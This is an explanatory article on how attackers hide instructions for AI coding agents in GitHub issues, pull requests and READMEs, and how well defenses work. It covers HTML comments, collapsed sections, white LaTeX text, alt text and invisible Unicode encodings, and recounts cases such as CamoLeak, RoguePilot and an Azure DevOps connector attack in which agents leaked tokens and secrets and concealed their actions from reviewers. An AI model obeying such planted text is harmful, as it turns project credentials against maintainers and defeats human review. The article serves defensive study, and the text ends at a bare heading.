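# Instructions to AI Agents Hidden in Issues and Comments: How They Are Concealed and How Well Defenses Work

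## What a maintainer sees and what an agent receives

Software projects on GitHub keep their code in repositories and discuss it in issues (bug reports and feature requests), pull requests (proposed changes) and comments on both. Many projects now also run agents, which are programs built on a language model that read this text and use tools to act on it, for example by labelling issues, reviewing code or writing changes. On a public repository, people with no role in the project can also open issues and post comments. Some of them leave instructions for the project's agents in text that the page does not display. The maintainers, who have authority over the project and decide what its agents work on, therefore see no sign of these instructions.

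Somebody did this in July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. On the page, issue 28575 was an ordinary bug report about a crash on startup when the user's access key contained special characters. The text its author typed also contained an HTML comment, a passage marked as a note, which GitHub never displays. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found the issue in a census of GitHub and published both the displayed text and the typed text.

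The commenter addressed the agent that checks Gemini CLI's new issues for duplicates, invented a maintenance mode, and told the agent to drop its normal task and use its shell tool to run a command. The command would have copied an access token, which the agent's automated job uses to act on the repository, to a place that later steps of the job can read. The copy would have been stored in disguised form under a name resembling the agent's usual output, and any later step that printed or posted the value would have leaked it. The commenter used the shell tool's real name, so they had evidently studied the project's configuration first. The census recorded what people had posted but not whether it worked, so this case is evidence only of an attempt. The hidden text was still in place when Nakibly and Babo checked again on November 10, 2026.

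### From stored text to page and to prompt

GitHub stores an issue as the raw text its author typed. This text is in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks mark bold type and number signs mark headings. The raw text reaches the maintainer and the agent by different routes.

When a maintainer opens the issue in a browser, GitHub builds a formatted page from the raw text, the rendered view. In its specification of the Markdown dialect it supports, GitHub describes a conversion to HTML, the language of web pages, followed by further processing and sanitization. For files in a repository, GitHub lists the steps in more detail:

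1. A software library converts the raw text to HTML.
2. A sanitizer removes whatever could harm the reader, including scripts and inline styles (formatting commands attached to a single element).
3. A highlighter colours any blocks of code.
4. Further filters add emoji, task lists and automatic links.
5. The finished HTML appears on the site.

Rendering therefore changes how some of the author's text looks and hides some of it entirely. HTML comments are hidden by design. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax*, its guide for ordinary users, recommends them as the way to hide content from the rendered page.

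An agent usually skips all of this and gets the issue through GitHub's programming interface. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues* lists the forms in which the interface can return an issue's body: raw Markdown, text only, rendered HTML, or all three. If the agent's developer does not specify a form, the agent receives raw Markdown, the documented default, with the hidden parts left in.

An agent can also receive the text through a GitHub workflow, an automated job that runs when something happens in a repository. GitHub passes the workflow a record of the event, including the text. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, has a workflow called *Gemini Invoke* that runs Gemini CLI and gives the agent a pull request's title and body from that record, along with a token for the repository. Assistants in a code editor can fetch issues on demand through the Model Context Protocol, a standard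 for connecting models to outside tools. According to Nakibly and Babo, most agents receive the raw Markdown.

The last step is the prompt, the text that the model processes. The code editor Zed has a workflow for spotting duplicate issues (Zed's *Identify potential duplicate issues*). Its prompt begins with the project's instruction to classify a GitHub issue into one of the editor's areas. Headings for the issue's title and body follow, each with a placeholder for the reporter's text. Unless an earlier step strips it, an HTML comment in the issue would also appear there, a few lines below the project's instructions and in the same kind of plain English.

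The page maintainers see for issue 28575 showed a bug report. The raw text that Gemini CLI's agents work from contained the same report, followed by a second set of instructions.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. Someone places instructions in material that an agent reads as data, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. The company Orca Security calls one variant "passive prompt injection", in which the model processes the planted text automatically.

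A conventional program can keep commands separate from data. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, the programmer can send the query and the name separately, so the database never executes the name, whatever the customer typed. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's bug report as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it has to infer from wording and position which parts to act on.

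Zed's headings help with that inference, but a heading is only text, and a reporter can type one too. Markers around the untrusted text have the same weakness, since an outsider who guesses the closing marker can write it into an issue and continue as though the data had ended. Nakibly and Babo faced this problem in their own research when they used language models to classify text written by attackers. They wrapped the text in markers, deleted any forged copies of the markers from inside it, and instructed the models never to follow what it contained. Such precautions make a model less likely, sometimes much less likely, to follow hidden instructions, but they don't give it a boundary it can check.

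Attackers, whether or not they succeed, try to make their text look like legitimate instructions. The comment in issue 28575 looked like a legitimate system notice. It addressed the agent by its role, referred to a mode of operation and named a tool the agent really had. A developer's real instructions to such an agent would share most of these features.

The harm from following a planted instruction depends on the tools available. A chatbot without tools gives the user a bad answer, while an agent with tools can run a command, change a label, alter code or send a secret to a stranger.

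### Four kinds of agent

Nakibly and Babo divide the agents at work on GitHub into four classes, which differ in what they read and what they can do.

| Kind of agent | Its work | What usually starts it | Powers it typically holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Labels, sorts and prioritizes new issues and looks for duplicates | Anyone opening an issue | A token that can write labels and comments; sometimes a shell |
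| Code review | Comments on pull requests; may approve them or request changes | A new pull request, or a request for a review | Reading the code and writing to pull requests |
| Continuous integration (CI) | Works inside the jobs that build and test a project's code | Whatever event starts the job | A shell and the job's environment, which often includes tokens and secrets |
| Coding | Implements changes | A maintainer assigning an issue, or a developer asking in an editor | Editing code and proposing it in a pull request |

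Triage agents are the easiest agents for a stranger to reach. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) calls triage the "hello world" of agent workflows. When someone opens an issue, the agent analyses it, searches the code and other issues, posts a comment and applies labels. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* says its triage agent starts immediately after an issue is created, so no maintainer has to act first. Workflows triggered by new issues are older than agents. GitHub's tutorial *Add labels to issues* includes a workflow of a few lines that uses no model, runs on every new issue and holds a token with permission to write to issues. If an agent replaces the fixed labelling command, the outsider's text affects what the workflow does with that token.

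An attacker gains little from a token that can only change labels. The risk is greater when an agent has more access than its job requires, such as a duplicate checker with a shell, running in a job whose environment contains a token. Google offers controls for this, and its announcement of Gemini CLI's GitHub integration, *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, recommends a list of approved shell commands and a separate identity for the agent with only the permissions it needs. But each project has to set these up for itself, and practice varies.

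Review agents tend to have narrower permissions. The review job in Flutter's *Gemini Dispatch* can read the repository's contents and write to pull requests but cannot change the code directly, so the risk is more that the agent will endorse a bad change than make one. CI agents tend to have broader access, because build and test jobs often need credentials and the agent runs in the same environment.

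The limits on coding agents depend heavily on the product. GitHub has described the rules for its Copilot coding agent in some detail. Only users with write access to a repository can assign the agent to an issue. It can open a pull request but cannot commit to the main branch, and the project's automated checks do not run on its work until a person starts them. GitHub also restricts the agent's network access with a firewall, withholds CI secrets by default and revokes the agent's token when the session ends. On public repositories, the agent reads comments only from users with write access. This excludes a large amount of untrusted text, but the rule does not cover the issue itself, which any user may have written on an open-source project.

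### Who writes, and whose agent reads

The same instruction threatens different people in an issue than it does in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. Maintainers write the README, and it is read by visitors' agents, typically coding assistants that developers elsewhere have asked to integrate the project's library. An attack through the README therefore requires either a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users or someone who can get a change past the maintainers.

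The roles are reversed in issues, pull requests and comments, which outsiders write and the maintainers' own agents read, often with access to the project's credentials. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. In issue 28575, the attacker could not read the token but could write to the agent, which could read it.

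For the same reason, the wording of a hidden instruction is not enough to establish whether it is an attack. A project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring its software, while an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack by its victim. They count hidden text as an attack if it aims to turn somebody else's agent against the person or project it works for, regardless of who wrote the text. This rule is sensible, but a filter that looks only at wording cannot apply it, because the rule requires information about who wrote the text and whose agent will read it.

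### What counts as hidden

From here on, "hidden text" means text that is in the agent's input but does not appear in the rendered view. If a filter deletes an HTML comment before the agent receives the issue, the comment is not hidden text for that agent, even though it remains in GitHub's stored copy. An HTML comment pasted into a code block is not hidden text either, because GitHub displays the contents of a code block character by character.

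Anyone can read the hidden text in a public issue by requesting the issue's raw text, and for Markdown files GitHub provides a button that switches from the formatted page to the source. Most hidden text is harmless guidance from issue templates. Many projects put guidance such as "describe what you expected to happen" inside HTML comments in a template, and GitHub copies it into every issue that people open with that template.

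An injection can also be visible to maintainers. SecurityWeek reported on a group of attacks called Comment and Control, in which researchers targeted three agents. They attacked Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks code for security problems, by putting instructions in the title of a pull request, where any maintainer could read them. They attacked GitHub's Copilot agent with instructions hidden in an HTML comment. Both attacks are indirect prompt injection, but removing every invisible character and HTML comment from the agent's input would have left the instructions in the title intact.

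Some instructions are displayed on the page but go unread. A maintainer who skims a pasted error log will miss an instruction on line 400, just as they would miss one in an HTML comment. A careful reader can find the line in the log, but even they can't find hidden text by looking only at the rendered page.

### Two reasons to hide an instruction

A person often decides whether a coding agent works on an issue, so the attacker needs that person's cooperation. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated such an attack on Copilot in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025). The attacker opens a helpful-looking issue on a public repository, a maintainer assigns Copilot to fix it, and the injected instructions lead Copilot to insert a backdoor into the software. A maintainer who could see the instructions would be unlikely to assign the issue, so the attack depends on concealing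 them.

GitHub treats hidden directives as a central risk for its hosted agents because malicious users could trick maintainers into running an agent on them. When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, it is also unclear whether the order came from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it. The agent acts for the maintainer and with the maintainer's permissions, but an outsider may have written most of its task.

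A developer can hand a task to an agent without realizing it. GitHub lets developers open a codespace, a development environment that runs in the cloud, directly from an issue. According to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026), doing so automatically fed the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt, even if a stranger had written it. Researchers at Orca Security, who discovered the flaw, used hidden instructions in an issue to obtain the codespace's access token and take over the repository.

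An attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to run an agent that starts automatically. A triage agent will read a new issue whether or not the text looks suspicious to people, and it may well finish before any maintainer has opened the page. The agent would receive the instructions even if they were in plain view, but hiding them keeps the attack unnoticed before and after the agent runs. Nakibly and Babo found that attackers typically put the payload after a plausible visible report, often a short bug description or a typo correction, so that the issue passes human inspection. Maintainers who see what looks like a normal bug report have no reason to delete it, check what their agent did with it, or replace a token that may have leaked.

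If a maintainer must assign the issue to the agent, showing them everything the agent will receive gives them a chance to refuse. If the agent runs as soon as an issue opens, this display comes too late to prevent anything, unless the project makes the agent wait for a person or removes the hidden text first.

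## Hiding text with markup: HTML comments, collapsed sections and white text

Markup is notation that controls how text looks, such as the asterisks around a bold word. GitHub's Markdown also has notation for HTML comments, collapsed sections, formulas, images and links, and an author can use each of these to include words that a reader of the page is unlikely to see. These are ordinary features, so an attacker can use them without finding a flaw in GitHub.

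The techniques differ in how hard the text is for a maintainer to find. An HTML comment never appears on the page, while the text in a collapsed section appears after a click. White text is on the page but can't be read against a white background. Image descriptions and link addresses are attached to images and links that the maintainer does see. In every case, an agent that reads the raw text receives all the words and the markup around them.

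| Technique | What GitHub does with the text | What the maintainer sees | What would reveal the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Leaves it off the page | Nothing | Opening the raw text |
| Collapsed section | Folds it under a heading | The heading and a small triangle | One click |
| White text in a formula | Typesets it in the author's chosen colour | Blank space | A dark colour theme, or the raw text |
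| Image description | Attaches it to the image | The image | A screen reader, or an image that fails to load |
| Link address | Attaches it to the link's wording | The wording | Hovering over the link |

### HTML comments

An HTML comment opens with `<!--` and closes with `-->`. Under GitHub's Markdown specification, a line that starts with the opening mark begins a block of raw HTML, which runs until a line that contains the closing mark, even if there are blank lines, headings or lists in between. The converter does not interpret the contents, and browsers do not display HTML comments. If the author forgets the closing mark, the block extends to the end of the text, so people who fill in an issue template carelessly sometimes hide their own bug report.

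An HTML comment can hold any amount of ordinary prose, including paragraphs and numbered steps, and the rendered page shows no gap or icon in its place. A maintainer with permission to edit the issue can find the comment by pressing the edit button to open the raw text, but would need a reason to do so.

Markdown link definitions can also hide text. A link definition puts a link's address on its own line with a label, which the author can use elsewhere in the text. If the text never uses the label, GitHub displays nothing for that line, and programmers have long used such lines as makeshift comments. A defense that looks only for HTML comments will miss text hidden this way.

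HTML comments also look ordinary to anyone who reads the raw text. Nakibly and Babo say authors prefer them partly for this reason, since a comment needs no special characters or styling and projects already use comments everywhere for legitimate purposes. Issue templates are full of them, review bots use them to store state between runs, and dependency-update bots leave debugging information in them, so a maintainer who opens the raw text of a busy pull request will expect to find several. Nakibly and Babo had to filter out these machine-made comments before they could study the rest, and then compare what remained with each project's templates to work out who had written it. A project that rejected every issue containing a comment might reject most of the legitimate reports filed through its own template.

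Programmers understand that a computer should ignore text marked as a comment, but language models do not reliably ignore it. Researchers at Legit Security and Orca Security each began with a harmless, visible instruction, which Copilot followed. They then put instructions in HTML comments, which kept them from appearing on the page, and Copilot followed those too.

### CamoLeak: a hidden comment in a pull request

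Copilot Chat, an assistant on GitHub, answers questions about code using the repository's contents, including its pull requests. In June 2025, a researcher put an instruction to Copilot in the description of a pull request. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* recounts that the researcher first left the instruction visible and then moved it into an HTML comment. GitHub sent the repository's owner the usual notification about the pull request, but the hidden instruction did not appear in it.

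To trigger the attack, the researcher logged in as a different user, opened the pull request and asked Copilot Chat to explain it. The hidden comment shaped the answer. Copilot Chat works with the permissions of the person asking, so it could read private repositories that the comment's author could not. In the demonstrations, it recommended a malicious software package to the user and used images in the chat to leak the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project.

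By August 14, 2025, GitHub had fixed the vulnerability by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. This closed the route through which data had leaked unnoticed. It did not stop Copilot Chat from recommending a malicious package, which requires no images, and Legit Security reports no change to how Copilot Chat handled hidden comments.

The disclosure became public in October. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists a report dated October 8 and classes the case as an incident that caused actual harm. This classification overstates the evidence, because Legit Security describes its own researcher's tests on one of the company's own private repositories and gives no sign that anyone else used the method.

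### RoguePilot: a hidden comment in an issue

RoguePilot, the attack on codespaces, worked only if the developer opened the codespace from an issue, because GitHub then passes the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt. When the codespace is opened from a pull request or a commit, GitHub only loads the relevant version of the code.

Orca Security first tested a visible instruction. It wrote a polite request for a dark mode, followed by a line telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, and Copilot did. The researchers noted that a developer or repository owner could easily spot and flag such a line, so they used HTML comments for the real attack.

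In that attack, Copilot read the codespace's access token, which usually has read and write access to the repository, and leaked it through an editor feature that downloads files describing data formats. A safeguard kept Copilot's file tools inside the project's folder, but the attackers bypassed it with a pull request they had prepared, which contained a link to a file outside the folder. The hidden instruction to fetch that pull request looked legitimate because the issue referred to the pull request.

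Orca Security reports that GitHub responded promptly and worked with the company throughout the remediation, but it does not specify what GitHub changed. It advises vendors, among other things, to treat the text of issues and pull requests as untrusted and to stop prompting agents passively. Ending passive prompting would have helped here however the text was hidden, because the developer would have had to choose to give Copilot the issue. It would not have helped with CamoLeak, where the victim chose to ask Copilot.

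### The Azure DevOps connector: protection on some tools only

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's platform for hosting code and running builds and releases. Its pull request descriptions accept Markdown and, as on GitHub, the web page hides HTML comments while the API returns them word for word. Microsoft's official connector, a Model Context Protocol server, lets an agent read pull requests, run release jobs, open wiki pages and update work items with the credentials of whoever is running the agent.

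On July 21, 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a way to abuse the connector. According to Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026), Manifold researcher Francisco Rosales hid instructions for the agent in a comment inside a pull request description. The agent was to approve the pull request, start a release in a different project, open a wiki page that held production secrets, post the page's contents as a comment, and leave all of this out of its summary for the reviewer.

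A reviewer then asked their agent to review the pull request, and the agent followed the whole list. Manifold confirmed the attack with Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The attacker had no rights in the other project, but reviewers tend to be senior people with access to many projects. The reviewer could have taken every action in the chain, so ordinary access control didn't block any of them. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, likewise says the agent reaches sensitive data through the developer's permissions.

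Microsoft had already added spotlighting to the connector to defend against this kind of attack. Spotlighting wraps outside text in markers so that the model can distinguish data from instructions. Microsoft applied it to the tools that return wiki pages and the output of build and release jobs, but not to the tool that returns pull request descriptions, so the hidden comment reached the model unmarked.

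During the attack, the agent opened the wiki page with a protected tool, and the protection made no difference. Spotlighting can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a wiki page, but a model that has already accepted instructions from elsewhere can still copy the page. One unprotected source of text can therefore undo the protection on all the others. Extending spotlighting to pull request descriptions would help, though a model can still ignore the markers.

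It is unclear whether Microsoft has since done so. Its security team acknowledged the report, but *Invisible Ink*, dated July 22, says that no fix had shipped. On August 5, Microsoft announced the general release of a hosted version of the connector in *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026). The announcement does not mention the flaw or spotlighting. It does mention a recent consolidation of the tools in the version that users run themselves, which may or may not have changed the affected tool. Teams that use the connector would be wise to assume, until they check, that pull request descriptions still arrive unmarked.

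### What the vendors closed, and what attackers do with comments

*Invisible Ink* explains the Azure DevOps attack using programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta". An agent risks leaking secrets when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Each is fine by itself, but most useful agents have all three. GitHub responded to CamoLeak by removing one way of sending data out. Microsoft's spotlighting addresses the untrusted content, but only where Microsoft applied it. Limiting an agent to the one project under review, as Secure.com recommends, would reduce the private data it can reach.

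In CamoLeak, RoguePilot and the Azure DevOps attack, someone with legitimate access set the agent to work on a page that looked harmless. That person's involvement is a weak safeguard, and Secure.com points out that teams are losing it as they move towards review bots that start automatically, with nobody prompting each run or reading each result.

Security researchers carried out all three attacks as demonstrations, but others are trying the same technique. Microsoft (2026) observed someone hiding instructions in the HTML comment of an issue on a copy of a major open-source documentation project. An AI bot on the copy automatically read every new issue and tried to resolve it, using tools to search the code, read files and open pull requests. Microsoft describes the attempt as cross-site scripting, which plants code to run in the browsers of a site's visitors. It believes the person was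 using the copy to test which instructions worked before disclosing or exploiting them. If so, the attempts that appear on well-known repositories may use instructions that have already worked in tests elsewhere.

Some attackers also disguise the text inside the comment. People can't see the comment anyway, so the disguise is aimed at filters. Nakibly and Babo found a README whose comment contained only a string of digits and letters. It decoded to an instruction for any language model to ignore its previous instructions and buy a particular cryptocurrency token. In another project, one attacker filed the same request twice, the second time with its characters altered to get past filters. Disguising the text has two drawbacks for the attacker. The model must decode it before it can obey, and an encoded string among plain English notes looks odd to anyone who opens the raw text.

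Even when the instruction is hidden, everybody can see what the agent does afterwards, such as approving a pull request or posting a strange comment. This is presumably why Rosales's comment included an instruction to leave the agent's actions out of the summary. Nakibly and Babo describe a similar attempt on a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One user requested a new command and, in hidden text, a secret award of a million points whenever anybody used it. The user also asked the agent to keep this part quiet during review and suggested disguising the user's name in the code. An owner who read the finished code closely could still have caught it. Even without seeing the instruction, maintainers can check what an agent did if they look at its changes and the log of its actions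 instead of relying on its own account.

### Collapsed sections

The HTML "details" element hides text under a short heading until the reader clicks the heading. GitHub allows the element in Markdown, and its user documentation explains how to make collapsed sections with it. Under the Markdown specification, the element's opening tags start a block of raw HTML that lasts only until the next blank line, after which normal Markdown resumes. A collapsed section can therefore contain headings, lists, code and images, like any other part of an issue.

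A collapsed section shows the maintainer only a small triangle and a heading chosen by its author, such as "Full error log". The agent receives the heading and everything beneath it as continuous text, with a few tags marking the collapsed part. Collapsing a thousand lines reduces them to one line on the maintainer's screen but leaves them at full length in the agent's input.

Whether a collapsed section counts as hidden text is debatable. It arguably does, because a maintainer can read every word on the screen and still miss the instruction. Whoever writes the issue or comment chooses what to collapse and what heading to give it, so an attacker could put the instruction under a heading that readers are unlikely to open. This is more deliberate than burying a line in a long log and hoping that nobody scrolls down.

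Collapsed text is better grouped with instructions that are displayed but go unread than with hidden ones. GitHub sends the folded text to the reader's browser as part of the page, marks its place with a visible control, and shows it to anyone who clicks. A careful reader can therefore find the instruction in the rendered view, which is impossible with an HTML comment.

People who file good bug reports often put logs or system details in collapsed sections, and bots do the same with long release notes. A triage or coding agent may need this material, so deleting every collapsed section from its input would make it less effective, whereas deleting HTML comments usually does little harm. It is better for the person to open the sections before handing the issue to an agent, or for the tool that hands it over to display them already open. Neither helps when a triage agent starts by itself.

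There appears to be no documented case of an injection in a collapsed section. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because Nakibly and Babo's detector extracted only HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments, and would have missed text in collapsed sections. Attackers do have a reason to prefer HTML comments, which are just as easy to write and don't leave a clickable triangle on the page. That preference could change as more platforms remove HTML comments before their agents read an issue.

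### White text and other styling

On most of the web, the simplest way to hide text is to make it the same colour as the background. Web pages set their colours, sizes and positions with a styling language called CSS, and an author who controls the CSS can also shrink text to nothing or tell the browser not to display it.

GitHub does not let users hide text by coloring it white. Its Markdown specification lists nine HTML tags that the converter disables, including `<style>`, and the sanitizer then removes any styling from individual elements. The main reason is to protect human visitors, not agents. Anyone can comment on a public repository, and a stranger who could style a comment freely could stretch it over GitHub's own buttons or draw a false login form on a page that people trust.

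The sanitizer removes the styling but keeps the words, so text that its author meant to hide appears normally on github.com, where any maintainer can read it.

Formulas are an exception. GitHub displays mathematics written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation with its own colour command. When the sanitizer runs, a formula is still plain text between dollar signs, with no HTML styling to remove. A separate program then typesets the formula and applies the colour. Removing the styling at that point would break the formula, because typeset mathematics needs precise sizes and positions. An author can therefore set words in white, so that the maintainer sees empty space on a white page while the agent receives the words and the colour command.

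White text in a formula is easier to notice than an HTML comment. GitHub offers a dark theme, in which white words stand out. The attacker can't know which theme a maintainer uses, and if a project has several maintainers, at least one probably uses the dark theme. The words also take up room, so a long passage leaves a noticeable gap. Prose is awkward to write in a formula because the notation normally ignores the spaces between words. In the raw text, English sentences look much stranger in a formula than in a comment. These drawbacks may explain why Nakibly and Babo found no instructions to agents in white formulas when they searched the READMEs of two million projects.

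Researchers have nevertheless shown that the technique can work. In May 2025, before CamoLeak, Legit Security disclosed a vulnerability in GitLab Duo, the assistant built into GitLab, a rival platform to GitHub. Duo would follow instructions planted in places such as comments and merge requests, GitLab's equivalent of pull requests, and could be made to leak private source code. The researchers concealed the instructions in several ways, including as white text in formulas. Duo had the same weakness as Copilot Chat, and GitLab fixed the vulnerability after Legit Security reported it.

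Styling that GitHub removes can still take effect elsewhere. Package registries (the sites from which developers download libraries), documentation sites and the preview panes of code editors often display the same README as github.com, but each converts the file with its own rules about what to remove. According to Nakibly and Babo, such sites apply styling that github.com strips, including the command that hides an element. A maintainer on GitHub can therefore see a sentence that is invisible to a developer reading the README on a registry, while the developer's coding agent receives it from either source.

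A README is therefore better checked on github.com, where the sanitizer exposes text that the styling was meant to hide. For the same reason, hiding an instruction with CSS alone is a poor way to attack a project's own maintainers, who mostly read issues and comments on github.com. It is more of a threat to people who use the project's code. Nakibly and Babo found one README among the two million with an instruction to agents hidden this way.

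### Image descriptions and link addresses

The remaining techniques attach hidden text to something visible. In Markdown, a writer inserts an image by typing a description followed by the image's address. Under the specification, the description becomes the image's alternative text, which browsers show only if the image fails to load and which screen readers read aloud. A sighted maintainer looking at a screenshot therefore wouldn't see an instruction hidden in its description, and a colleague who uses a screen reader might be the only person on the project to notice it.

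The agent, by contrast, gets only the image's description and address, unless someone has equipped it to fetch and examine images. A good description helps such an agent for the same reason it helps a blind reader, but the notation allows any text there, including text unrelated to the picture. An image can also have a title, which appears only when the reader holds the pointer over the image.

Image addresses are even harder to inspect from the page. When a text includes an image from another site, GitHub replaces the image's address with one that goes through its own relay server, Camo. According to Legit Security, the rendered page then does not directly expose the original address. A maintainer who copies the image's address from the browser gets GitHub's replacement, while an agent with the raw Markdown has the address the author typed.

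Links can hide text in a similar way. The author writes the clickable text, an address and an optional title, and the page shows the clickable text. Readers can see the address in a corner of the browser by hovering over the link, though a long one is usually cut short, and phones have no pointer to hover with. Long addresses are often innocent. A link to a filtered search or a failed build may contain hundreds of characters of settings and identifiers, and few people read past the site's name. An agent receives every character, including any words someone has placed among the settings.

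Text in any of these places counts as hidden, but readers are more likely to find it than an HTML comment because an ordinary action such as hovering can reveal it. These places also have less room for instructions. A description of several paragraphs attached to a small screenshot would look odd to anyone who opened the raw text, and the words in a web address have to fit between punctuation marks.

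In the disclosed attacks, attackers mostly used images and links to send stolen data out, as in CamoLeak, and put the instructions themselves in HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo did not search image descriptions or link URLs, so how often people use them to address agents is unknown. Defenders also can't strip them out as they would HTML comments, because an agent asked to fix a bug may need to follow the link to the failing build, and one that cannot view images may have to rely on the description to know what a screenshot shows.

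## Hiding text with invisible Unicode characters

Invisible Unicode characters don't show up on GitHub's formatted page or in its editing box, so a maintainer can't find them by opening the issue's raw text, as they could with an HTML comment. The agent still receives them along with the visible text.

### How a character can have no shape

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that almost all software follows, gives each character a number called a code point, which programmers write as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal (base-16) number. The capital letter H is U+0048. To display an H, software looks up a drawing of it in a font. Storing a character and drawing it are separate steps, so a text can contain characters that no font has a drawing for.

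Some Unicode characters are invisible by design because they only affect the text around them, for example by marking where a line may break or whether two letters should join. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, in which 130 left no visible trace.

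Whether the characters are invisible also depends on the program displaying them. In 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* linked to a sample file with these characters. Some readers saw nothing unusual, but others saw a string of accented letters and symbols, apparently because their software guessed the wrong text encoding. GitHub's pages declare their encoding, so maintainers can't rely on this error to reveal hidden text.

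Four families of characters matter here. The table compares how many invisible characters each needs to hide a message of 12 English characters.

| Family | Ordinary purpose | Invisible characters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Regional flag emoji | 12 |
| Zero-width characters | Joining letters, separating them and breaking lines | 96 |
| Variation selectors | Choosing between forms of a character | 12 |
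| Direction controls | Mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts | Cannot hide the message, only reorder it |

### Tag characters

Tag characters mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Unicode added them in 2001 to label a text's language invisibly. It later discouraged that use and repurposed most of the characters for flag emoji. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), virtually no font displays tag characters.

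The code point of each tag character is the matching ASCII code plus hexadecimal E0000, so "HI" becomes U+E0048 U+E0049. The last column shows the bytes stored in UTF-8, the usual format for Unicode text.

| Letter | ASCII code | Tag character | Stored bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 48 | U+E0048 | F3 A0 81 88 |
| I | 49 | U+E0049 | F3 A0 81 89 |

A defender can reverse the arithmetic to recover the hidden text. A program finds every code point between U+E0020 and U+E007E and subtracts E0000, so U+E0048 becomes 48, the code for H. This requires no key or guesswork. The sample file at Language Log appeared to contain a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A short script that printed each character's code found 12 tag characters inside, spelling "Language Log".

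Tools can also search the stored bytes for tag characters, which all start with F3 A0, according to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*. Most variation selectors start with the same two bytes, so a tool that needs to tell the two kinds apart must also check the third byte, which is always 80 or 81 in a tag character.

Instructions in tag characters are rare in READMEs. Nakibly and Babo found only one addressed to agents. The text instructed language models, especially Copilot, to compliment one contributor on every commit, use an honorific for the repository's author and keep the request secret.

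### Zero-width characters

The zero-width space marks a place where a line may break. The zero-width non-joiner keeps neighbouring letters apart, and the zero-width joiner links them. None of the three corresponds to a letter, so hiding words in them requires a code.

The simplest code is binary, with one invisible character standing for 0 and another for 1. Eight binary digits can represent any ASCII character. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1, which turned a 12-character message into 96 invisible characters.

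Any two invisible characters can encode hidden text. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* hides Chinese text and an emoji using "invisible times" and "invisible plus", two characters meant for mathematical formulas. A filter that lists only the familiar zero-width characters would miss these two.

Decoding is harder than with tag characters because the defender has to work out which character means 0 and how many digits make up a letter. Detection is easier, since ordinary writing doesn't need 96 invisible characters in a row and a defender can treat such a run as suspicious without decoding it.

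### Variation selectors

A variation selector follows another character and sets which form of it is displayed, such as a colourful heart instead of a plain black one. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, 16 in the original set and 240 added later (*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, 2025). A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte of hidden data.

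A writer can attach a long string of selectors to a single emoji, and the reader sees only the emoji. The security company FireTail warns in *peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern llms* (2026) that an analyst checking an AI system's input logs by eye may see a harmless emoji and move on. Embrace The Red found that the selectors appear to work even without an emoji.

### Direction controls

English runs from left to right, and Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. When a line mixes them, direction controls set the order in which software displays the words. One of these controls, the right-to-left override, makes the text after it run backwards, so a stored "abc" appears on the page as "cba".

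The control characters are invisible, but the letters they rearrange remain visible, so the reordered text is not hidden text as defined earlier. The danger is that a maintainer reads the displayed order while the agent receives the stored order. The security researchers Boucher and Anderson showed with an attack called Trojan Source that the same mismatch could hide vulnerabilities in code from human reviewers. GitHub now shows a warning on files that contain these control characters.

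### Why a model can read what a person cannot

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer converts it into tokens. The tokenizer works from code points or stored bytes and doesn't use fonts, so it can't detect whether a character is invisible. According to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025), Llama 3, several generations of Qwen, and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 have used tokenizers that work on bytes. Such a tokenizer can convert any stored text into tokens, including invisible text.

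An invisible character takes up no space on the page, but it often adds several tokens to the model's input because UTF-8 uses more than one byte for every character outside ASCII. In some of the tokenizers that *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* examined, more than 90% of the variation selectors took four tokens each.

A model may receive the tokens without understanding them. Tag characters are probably the easiest for a model because they keep the order of the alphabet. Their last byte rises by one from H to I, as in ASCII, and a model trained on enough examples could learn the correspondence. A binary code is harder to read directly because the model must split a long run of characters into groups of eight and convert each group. But a model that can run code can decode either kind of text with a few lines of Python.

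### Jules, Amp and Amazon Q

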